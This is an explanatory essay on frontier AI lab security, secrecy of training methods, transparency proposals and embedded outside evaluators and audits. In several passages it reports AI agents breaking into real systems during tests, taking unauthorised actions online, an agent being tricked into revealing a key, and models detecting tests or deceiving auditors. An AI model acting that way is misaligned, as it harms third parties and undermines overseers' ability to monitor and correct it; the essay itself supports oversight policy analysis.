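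After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account. In late September it paused training again, this time of its latest models, after agents probed US government websites, AP reported.

These pauses show that a leading lab will sometimes give up speed for safety. However, OpenAI stopped after its models had done something alarming, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a lab would stop for a danger that had not yet appeared. They also show that a lab can pause briefly without SL5 at little risk to its lead, since two weeks is a small part of a lead of several months and a rival would have to steal the model at just the right time to benefit. A pause of six months or a year would be a much harder test, because the lab would have to trust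 that its weights were safe from theft the whole time.

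## Should algorithms and research methods be kept secret as well as weights?

Labs have good reason to guard their newest and most valuable training methods, but the case for secrecy is weaker for methods than for weights. Methods are much harder to keep secret, and the measures that might keep them from a leading state would also slow research and shut out scientists who could spot mistakes. Secrecy about methods is also easy to abuse, because a company can cite security to withhold something it doesn't want to publish for other reasons.

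### Why a data limit can't protect a method

At the outgoing limit of one megabyte a second used as an example earlier, a terabyte of weights takes about 11.6 days to leave a data centre. Methods are far smaller. Even an elaborate one may fit in tens of thousands of lines of code, and 50,000 lines of 40 characters each come to two megabytes, which takes two seconds to send. A ten-page description of the main idea might be 50 kilobytes, which takes a twentieth of a second.

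Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem. For that description to take 11.6 days to send, the data centre would have to limit its output to one character every 20 seconds, which is too slow for anyone to use a model. A researcher who understood the idea could also still explain it to someone in conversation.

A method's value has little to do with its size. Experts consulted for a RAND study of algorithmic secrets by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some methods also become apparent once a product uses them. When a company releases a model that visibly reasons before it answers, competitors learn that the approach works. A subtle training trick may leave no sign in the finished model, so a lab has a better chance of keeping it secret.

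### What guarding methods demands of staff

RAND's study, published in July 2026, draws on a workshop and written assessments by 20 experts in security and AI. It lists 44 ways someone could obtain a lab's methods. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, learning them from former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

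The experts worried most about people. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and former employees who talk. RAND's main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. The study sets five security levels, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

| Level | How the lab divides its knowledge | What changes for staff |
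|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special division | Very little beyond ordinary security |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training, approved channels for sensitive work, formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research, spot checks, software that watches for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and the most sensitive material requires two people | Rules on foreign travel, duty to report relationships, review of publications and social media, checks on leaving work |
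| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Each level adds to the ones below it and also assumes suitable protection for the weights. A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its methods. RAND gives the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

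The first two levels impose little burden. Researchers would notice Level 3, but RAND compares it to what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change what it is like to be an AI researcher. The rule against working in several top compartments is especially awkward, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against states and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds tended to think shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money.

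Harsh rules could also backfire. Brundage points out that requiring a security clearance for everyone is impractical because American labs depend on many foreign staff, and that researchers who find the rules unbearable may join a competitor. A lab that went straight to level 5 might lose some of its secrets this way, since researchers who resigned would take what they know with them.

### Are methods worth the trouble?

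Brundage favors concentrating on weights. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, although some are probably worth protecting for a while. Weights are easier to protect because they are large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers can use a model through a controlled interface that never releases the weights, but colleagues can't use a method without knowing what it is.

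He also argues that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with chips, which are easier to control than ideas. This argument is less reassuring about China, which has large companies with chips and skilled engineers.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner emphasized methods instead. He thought in 2024 that labs were already inventing the techniques they would use to build AGI, so a lab that waited until it had AGI to tighten security might protect its weights after its methods had already leaked. He estimated that keeping these methods secret could give the United States an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

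That estimate can be checked against the rate of progress that RAND cites, which halves the computing power needed every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned nothing new would need ten times as much computing power as the leader after about 27 months, and a hundred times as much after about 53. A rival that found half of the improvement itself, measured in halvings, would need ten times as much only after about 53 months. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is therefore plausible over a few years, but the higher one requires either a long period or a rival that discovers very little.

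Chinese labs have made many discoveries themselves. RAND attributes DeepSeek's strong results in 2024 and 2025, achieved with far less computing power than its American competitors used, partly to better methods, many of which DeepSeek published. RAND uses "shelf life" to mean how long a method stays valuable before others discover it or something better replaces it. The equivalent in the earlier formula for weights is the number of months until a thief would have caught up anyway. Protecting a method that competitors will discover within six weeks doesn't justify a year of building work.

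Aschenbrenner believes that labs can keep their secrets. He argues that perhaps a few dozen people need to know how to implement a particular breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea, so a lab could vet and monitor those few closely. He compares labs to quantitative trading firms, whose employees could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour-long conversation but rarely do.

The comparison with trading firms supports level 3 better than level 5. These firms mainly have to worry about competitors and disloyal employees, and Aschenbrenner himself offers their practices as a defence against ordinary economic espionage. Those practices do not show that a company can keep a secret from an intelligence service that has made stealing it a top priority. To defend against such a service, he wants government help and restrictions much like those at RAND's top levels.

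The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because both allow for guarding a few important methods more tightly than the rest. Brundage's doubts are mainly about trying to protect everything. Anyone who expects AGI soon has more reason to protect methods now, because if it does come soon, today's methods are more likely to be used to build it.

Some methods may also be dangerous if they reach people who could never train a frontier model. RAND singles out techniques that improve a model after its main training, or get more out of it in use, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download. A method that made open models much better at designing pathogens would be worth keeping secret even if it gave no company a commercial advantage.

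### The lesson from cryptography

Computer security experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", which means relying on secrecy about how a system works to keep it safe. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole the system. Only the key, the piece of information that unlocks a particular message, has to stay secret.

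*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this experience to AI. It accepts that hiding a well-made system can make it harder to attack, but objects to relying on secrecy, because attackers can still find hidden flaws and designers who hide their work miss out on criticism that would improve it. When the US standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers, it requires entrants to publish their designs so that experts everywhere can try to break them first.

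This kind of openness allows for a delay before publication. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Hall and colleagues want similar rules for AI. The terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some AI researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings.

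An obvious reply is that a training method, unlike a cipher, is itself the valuable thing. Anyone who reads the method and has enough chips can build a better model, whereas someone who reads a cipher's design learns nothing about the messages it protects. A developer can also repair a flaw after a researcher reports it, or replace a stolen key, but can't make a rival forget a method.

The reply justifies keeping training methods secret, but not a lab's defences. Weights are like the key, and the system that guards them is like the cipher. If a lab published how its data limit works and how many people must approve a transfer, a thief would still need 11.6 days to extract each terabyte, and outside experts could point out a cable that the limit did not cover. Withholding the finer details might add some protection, as long as the lab did not depend on it. Safety claims also benefit from outside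 scrutiny. A lab's claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model is more credible after capable outsiders have tried and failed to defeat the monitoring.

Some methods make models both more useful and better aligned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RAND observes that anyone who had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every later language model in both ways. Publishing it gave competitors that advantage, but it also helped researchers everywhere make models follow instructions. Whether to share the next such technique depends on how the danger of rivals having stronger models compares with the danger of their having badly aligned ones. Someone who thinks alignment is hard, and that rivals will build powerful models regardless, has a strong reason to share it.

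Secrecy can also make a lab worse at noticing its own mistakes. An employee who suspects a serious error can't easily ask an outside expert about it, and in a lab that strictly compartmentalizes information, may not even be able to ask a colleague. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few teams, along with leaders and security staff, would know what a lab's latest systems could do.

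### Four designs for sharing research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed guarding weights very closely while publishing almost everything else. The proposal is part of Plan A, the group's recommended path in the scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together. The group compared four designs and roughly estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three.

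| Design | What leaves the research site | Can labs train new frontier models? | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and methods, but no weights except to guarded sites that run finished models | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Partly redacted reports, weights for guarded sites, and the researchers themselves | Yes | About 47% |
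| Algorithmic security | Only weights for guarded sites | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No | Not applicable |

Under total research transparency, the group's favourite option, some data centres would only run approved models for customers, while others would do research under American and Chinese monitoring. The research sites would keep the weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details in a sealed database that no person could read. Code, prompts and written records of models' reasoning would go into a second database, from which anyone could request material. The public would get a copy of whatever left a research site.

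The plan would limit all data leaving the site to about one megabyte a second, and bidders would compete for that capacity. The limit would make it slow to smuggle out weights, but the plan does not rely on it to keep methods from leaking. Outsiders could also buy computing time inside a research site and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a physical boundary with auditors from both countries. They could go home, and most leaks of methods would happen through them. Algorithmic security would prevent these leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their outside communication. People outside would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, because the auditors could not tell them enough to judge for themselves.

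The people who made the leak estimates describe themselves as inexperienced in security and would welcome better estimates from experts. For example, suppose better methods cut the computing power that a given model requires by a factor of 100, and a secret project gets the leaked share of this improvement, measured in halvings of the required computing power, but discovers nothing itself. To match the open projects, it would need about 5 times their computing power under total transparency, 11 times under filtered transparency and 52 times under algorithmic security. Filtered transparency therefore about doubles the computing power the secret project needs, and algorithmic security, which confines everyone to the site, multiplies it by nearly five again.

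The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Governments would have to decide which capabilities and research directions were too dangerous. If only company employees knew the facts, officials would depend on advice from people with a stake in the decision. Publication would let academics and rival companies check the reasoning, and let many more alignment researchers work with the newest models. It would also help expose secret loyalties, because outsiders could inspect the record of a model's training.

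The group also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. Its example is a model that reasons in numbers people can't read instead of in words, which might make it more capable but harder to monitor. Labs that fear a competitor will build such a model have a reason to build it first. If everyone could see and copy the result immediately, a lab would gain little from taking the risk. This is the earlier prize argument applied to methods. It is probably stronger here, because publication shares a method with every competitor, while a stolen model may stay with one thief.

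One evaluator's experience suggests that secrecy about training makes risks harder for outsiders to find. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, describes a risk assessment in which METR had to show that each question it put to the companies was clearly connected to misalignment. METR could not ask them to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a danger it had not already thought of. The author also admits that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

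The AI Futures Project acknowledges further drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could no longer keep the results private. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. More methods would reach secret projects. The group hopes to limit this by having regulators slow the discovery of new methods and steer companies towards improvements that need large amounts of computing power.

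Critics have attacked the plan for sharing too much. One, who wants AI research to stop, argued that most AI progress has come from researchers publishing their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer. If someone published a method for building extremely capable AI on modest hardware, rules for giant data centres would no longer contain the danger. The critic would rather restrict advanced knowledge to cleared researchers and punish those who spread it, and sees the resulting slowdown as the main benefit.

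Defenders replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also doubted that secrecy would help for long if both governments knew the method, since each could use it without telling the other. One defender thought a breakthrough on modest hardware was unlikely, because he estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. In that case, publishing a method does little for anyone without a big data centre. But total transparency could be disastrous if his estimate is wrong, and regulators couldn't undo the publication.

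The plan also depends on an agreement that does not exist. It assumes that the two governments can see what happens in each other's data centres and limit how companies use published methods. If a single American lab published everything today, its competitors could use the results without giving anything back, and no rule would stop them from going faster. The arguments for total transparency under Plan A therefore only weakly support one lab adopting it alone.

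### Is security an excuse for closing research?

Until about 2022, leading labs published many of their important methods. A clear break came in March 2023, when OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 technical report the model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used to train it, and the training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected this to change.

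Other labs became more restrictive later. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Such a delay at least lets a method become public once its commercial value has fallen, but it adds little security if rivals can still use the method six months later.

A broader measure also shows a decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 edition changed some of the questions and the list of companies, but a score of 40 still means that developers, on average, left most of the requested information undisclosed.

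What companies withhold is some evidence of their motives. A lab concerned only with theft would hide its training recipes and publish what a thief couldn't use. The index found that companies tended to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks. They disclosed less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether anyone could reproduce the results, and how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Overlap can make a model look more capable than it is, so disclosing it would embarrass a company with inflated scores, but it would give a thief almost no help.

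Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) identifies training data and environmental impact as other areas where companies disclose too little. Security could explain some of this, since a lab's data filtering methods are valuable and its electricity use may hint at the size of a training run. But knowing whether a lab had paid for the books it used would help copyright holders a great deal, and it is harder to see how it would help a foreign intelligence service.

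Customers also seem to influence disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares four companies that sell only to businesses with nine that serve consumers or both groups. The four scored about five times as many points on average for disclosing what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers may insist on this information before they buy. But the difference does not prove a commercial motive, because companies that sell only to businesses may also have less advanced models, and so less to protect.

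Aschenbrenner's account suggests more directly that the leading labs stopped publishing their advances more to protect commercial secrets than to stop Chinese spies. By 2024, he wrote, they had stopped publishing, yet thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. If the labs had mainly feared spies, it would have been odd to hide their methods from academics before protecting them against bribery and hacking. However, this is only one former employee's account, and declining to publish is so much easier than building real security that a lab worried about both competitors and spies might still have started there.

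The evidence therefore supports the charge that security is a pretext for keeping some information secret, but leaves open whether this is true of methods. Competition was a major reason for the first closures, by OpenAI's own account. Labs now have both commercial and security reasons to keep a new training method secret, and outsiders can rarely tell which was decisive. RAND doesn't try to settle which methods labs should share. It considers the spread of general improvements usually bad for the company that made them, but treats the effect on society as contested.

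A method that a company hides for profit is also hidden from a reckless rival, so a mixed motive doesn't make secrecy harmful. The motive matters more when a company cites security to refuse to share information that overseers need. A regulator could then ask what a thief would gain from that information. The company could answer fairly easily for an unpublished training recipe, but would struggle to do so for the overlap between its test questions and its training data.

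## Can auditors, evaluators and regulators work inside a hardened lab?

A lab can keep thieves out and still let outsiders check its work, but every outsider with access gives spies another person to bribe, trick or hack. Evaluators test the models, auditors check whether the company's claims are true and its practices adequate, and regulators enforce the law. Greater access helps them judge the lab better but also increases what a thief could gain through them.

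### What outsiders need to see

| Access | What it lets an outsider judge | Theft risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous abilities | Hardly any, since customers can do the same |
| Querying unreleased versions, with safeguards off and the reasoning visible | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | A stolen login gives the thief an unguarded model, and the reasoning helps anyone trying to distil it |
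| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | Whether it has abilities that ordinary questions miss, and how easily someone could undo its safety training | An intruder could retrain the model for his own purposes, though the weights can stay in the lab |
| Reading the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Whether the model is hiding something or behaves differently when it recognises a test | Very large if the weights leave the lab, much smaller if the outsider uses the lab's machines |
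| Internal documents and training records | Whether the lab follows its own rules, reports its tests fairly and discloses all its training runs | Methods and security plans, which are easy to copy or remember |
| Interviews with staff | How people make decisions in practice, and what the documents leave out | Secrets passed on in conversation, which are hard to trace |

Documents and interviews reveal the most about how a company behaves. Sharing them mainly risks exposing the company's methods and poses little risk to its weights. A lab that worries most about its weights can therefore be generous with documents and interviews, but a lab that has compartmentalized its methods will find this difficult.

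### Why querying a model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, shares METR's concern about internal use before release. It adds that the danger depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and that a model may detect that it is being tested.

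Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn more generally in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) against judging a company by one part of it. An auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked. The lab may loosen a filter after the test, or combine parts that were safe separately into something unsafe. It may also defend its public service well but not its weights. If one of a lab's 20 models has a dangerous flaw, an auditor who picks five at random will miss that model 75% of the time. If the company picks the five, the auditor may never see it.

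Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
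| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, rules that staff ignore | Problems in parts not sampled, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
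| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

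Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in more of them. The paper's cost figures are also very uncertain. Even so, $1 million is little more than 1% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so cost is unlikely to stop a frontier lab from accepting an AAL-2 audit.

### Five ways to combine access with security

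The simplest way to let evaluators test a model in a hardened lab is remote access. The lab runs the model on its own machines and the evaluator queries it over a protected connection, so the weights never leave those machines. OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5, which they tested for skills such as hacking and deception.

Remote access fails if someone breaks into the evaluator's systems. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, one of its researchers put an AI-written program on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the program silently turned off the login check. An attacker got an AI agent on the machine to reveal an access key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models repeatedly probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally exposed a database containing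 some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

The stolen key worked only for public models, because METR keeps access to unreleased ones separate. Under rules METR (2026) published in February, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. These barriers limited the damage in March, but they had not kept sensitive outputs out of the exposed database. METR has since hired a head of security. It would still find a leading intelligence service much harder to stop than the criminals it faced in May, so a lab at SL5 would take a considerable risk by letting METR query an unguarded model from outside.

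Bringing vetted evaluators on site reduces this risk, because they use the lab's computers and don't need to take sensitive data away. On-site work has also produced the best results so far. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported in March 2026 that the exercise had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found more vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. Outside access therefore improved security in both cases. However, an on-site evaluator can still remember a secret method, and a lab that approves each evaluator can turn away its sharpest critics.

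Secure rooms offer tighter control. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", where a small team can study confidential files under restrictions and stays out of business decisions that the files could influence. An AI lab could show auditors its training records in the same way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes plans for outside assessors, including a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. But the company controls the room, and if it can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments to hide the auditor's tests from the company as well as the company's secrets from the auditor.

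Protected computing hardware could let an outside evaluator test a lab's model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. The lab loads its model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the computer's owner cannot read, and the evaluator loads the questions. The enclave releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only with small systems that Anthropic does not sell. The method depends on chips whose protection is still incomplete, as the draft SL5 standard acknowledges. It also suits fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, because an auditor who notices something odd can't simply ask to see a related document.

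In the last method, a third party checks what a lab removes from a public report. The lab writes a full report on the risks of its models and blacks out some passages before publishing it. An evaluator reads both versions, asks for more evidence, and tells the public whether the cuts are reasonable. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the cuts justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the cuts in a later report, on the model Opus 4.6, against four criteria. When METR reviewed a third report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

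A reviewer who sees only the full report can't tell what Anthropic left out of both versions. METR's questions help with this, but Anthropic still supplies the answers. Evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to come across something that nobody thought to write down or wanted to.

### The halt to outside hacking tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while working in test environments run by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between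 the two companies. OpenAI reported a similar mistake in tests of its own models, also involving Irregular.

The tests did not put Anthropic's weights at risk, because they ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems. But evaluators often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and this put other organisations at risk. Government testers face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

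According to Reuters, Anthropic briefly halted its internal hacking tests and paused outside tests on unreleased models for "several weeks". On 31 August, Anthropic announced that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

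The pause was reasonable and lasted less than six weeks, but during that time Anthropic lost an independent check on how well its newest models could hack. If a lab released a model during such a pause, the public would have to rely on the lab's own tests or on older ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the lab to delay the release until outside tests resumed.

### What happened to the promised embedded evaluators?

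On 12 September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

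The first METR team started work with employee-like access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR's terms at Anthropic, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, are considerably broader than Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and further details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

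| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and selected tests and records |
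| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may black out only narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts; no published results on internal-only models |
| Can it explain the limits publicly? | Yes, if it thinks the cuts are excessive | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because those may be the most dangerous models and the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside management will see them.

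Critics also object to how little contact some assessors may have with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee approaches Apollo's team without being approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

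Security could explain some of these restrictions. OpenAI's internal messages probably contain valuable methods, and a hacker breached its messaging system in 2023. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and has given METR much wider access, which suggests OpenAI could do so too. Anthropic still withholds model architecture because its evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong reason. This exception is narrow enough that METR can still judge most of what the company does. It is too early to know whether Anthropic's openness will lead to leaks.

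METR's role at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 and OpenAI's pilots look somewhat weaker, though none of the companies has claimed a level. AAL-3 includes the authority to examine anything, which none of the arrangements grants. By late November, METR was working inside Anthropic, but Transluce had not yet started at OpenAI.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies also pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its four assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore meet the pledge, at least in its own view, by choosing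 its assessors and negotiating their access itself.

The embedded evaluations of 2026 are voluntary, so companies could end them or replace an evaluator whose findings they disliked. Legislation could make audits harder to avoid, and Illinois' new frontier AI law provides for outside audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a public-interest body to inspect the auditors.

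### Compartments and staff who speak up

Deep audits conflict most directly with the highest security levels. RAND's security level 5 for methods limits each person to one top compartment, but an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything. An auditor who used that authority fully would know more of the lab's secrets than almost any employee, and would be an obvious target for spies.

The lab could assign a different auditor to each compartment and let a lead auditor see only their conclusions. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. But dividing up the audit makes it harder to notice dangers that arise between compartments, such as when one team considers a model safe and another connects it to powerful tools. It might be better to give one or two people access to everything, with government-style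 vetting, and let them work only on site. No frontier lab has publicly tested an AAL-3 audit under SL5 conditions, so it is uncertain whether this would work.

Confidentiality agreements let a lab punish evaluators who leak. They deter careless people and those with a career to lose, but do little to stop a spy. They can also keep an evaluator from warning the public. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on labs and, outside official communications, to avoid broad statements like "no lab is close to having this ability." Apollo has the right to say publicly if OpenAI withholds something important from it. Such a right reduces this problem without revealing the secret.

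Employees can tell evaluators where to look, but a lab may treat such conversations as leaks. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

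Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An employee who sends an evaluator confidential files could be exposing a danger, leaking a valuable method, or both. A lab can avoid much of this conflict by naming evaluators whom any employee may contact privately and who receive sensitive evidence on the lab's own systems. The evidence would then stay inside the lab, and a worried employee would have less reason to send it to a journalist. But OpenAI requires Apollo to involve the company before talking to unapproved staff, which removes the privacy that would make such a channel useful.

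Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest rewarding employees who reveal theft or undeclared computing. Rewarding reports of theft would also help security, since staff may know about a breach that the company prefers to hide.

### Does strict security slow safety research?

Strict security may also hinder the researchers who are trying to make models safe. Much of their work is experimenting on the most capable model available, for instance by changing its training or trying to get around the systems that monitor it. Under strict security, fewer people can use that model and more experiments need approval. Researchers also hear less about other teams' results and can't freely use the newest models as assistants. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internals, could suffer especially, because its data may reveal too much about the weights to leave the secure network.

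Capabilities research would slow too, but safety research may slow more if it depends more on broad access to finished models. This possibility makes SL5 less attractive to someone who thinks alignment is hard and advanced AI is near, since safety researchers would then have little time to do their work.

One reply is that they could lose even more time to theft. Suppose a lab has a 12-month lead and will spend all of it on safety research. Strict security prevents theft but slows the research by 40%, so the lab does 7.2 months' worth. Without strict security, the research goes at full speed, but a theft would cut the lead to four months. If the probability of theft is p, the lab can then expect 12 − 8p months of research. Strict security therefore allows more safety research only if p is above 60%. If it slows the research by only 20%, the threshold falls to 30%.

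These figures exclude the other harm a thief could do, and counting it would strengthen the case for security. They are also based on the assumptions that the lab would spend its lead on safety and that slower work on capabilities would not let rivals catch up sooner, both of which may be too optimistic.

The slowdown also depends on how a lab designs its security. It can set up experiments inside the secure network, approve common types of experiment in advance, and give safety researchers priority for access and computing power. Outside researchers could submit experiments to run there without handling the weights. If the lab waits until a crisis to make these arrangements, its safety staff and evaluators could lose months of work just when the models are most dangerous.

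## Does stronger security concentrate power?

Stronger security can help one lab stay ahead of other developers and leave a few people inside that lab with knowledge and tools that nobody else has. It can also stop those people from misusing a model. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the security rules apply to the lab's leaders.

### Fewer developers, and fewer people who know

Guarding model weights holds back only those developers behind the frontier who would otherwise have stolen them, so smaller labs that obey the law lose nothing. Keeping methods secret slows all developers behind the frontier, since they all read published research. A lab that guards its weights but still publishes its older methods will therefore reduce the number of capable developers much less than one that stops publishing.

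The effect has been small so far for released models, with open models only months behind. It could grow quickly once a lab's internal models do most of its research. In the earlier example, a lab working at five times its ordinary speed extended its lead from 12 months' worth of work to 24 in three months. If nobody else could use or copy its internal model, that lab might soon be the only developer at the frontier.

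Selling access to a model spreads less power than it seems to. The company can refuse requests, keep its best model for itself, or cut customers off in a crisis, when they would need the model most.

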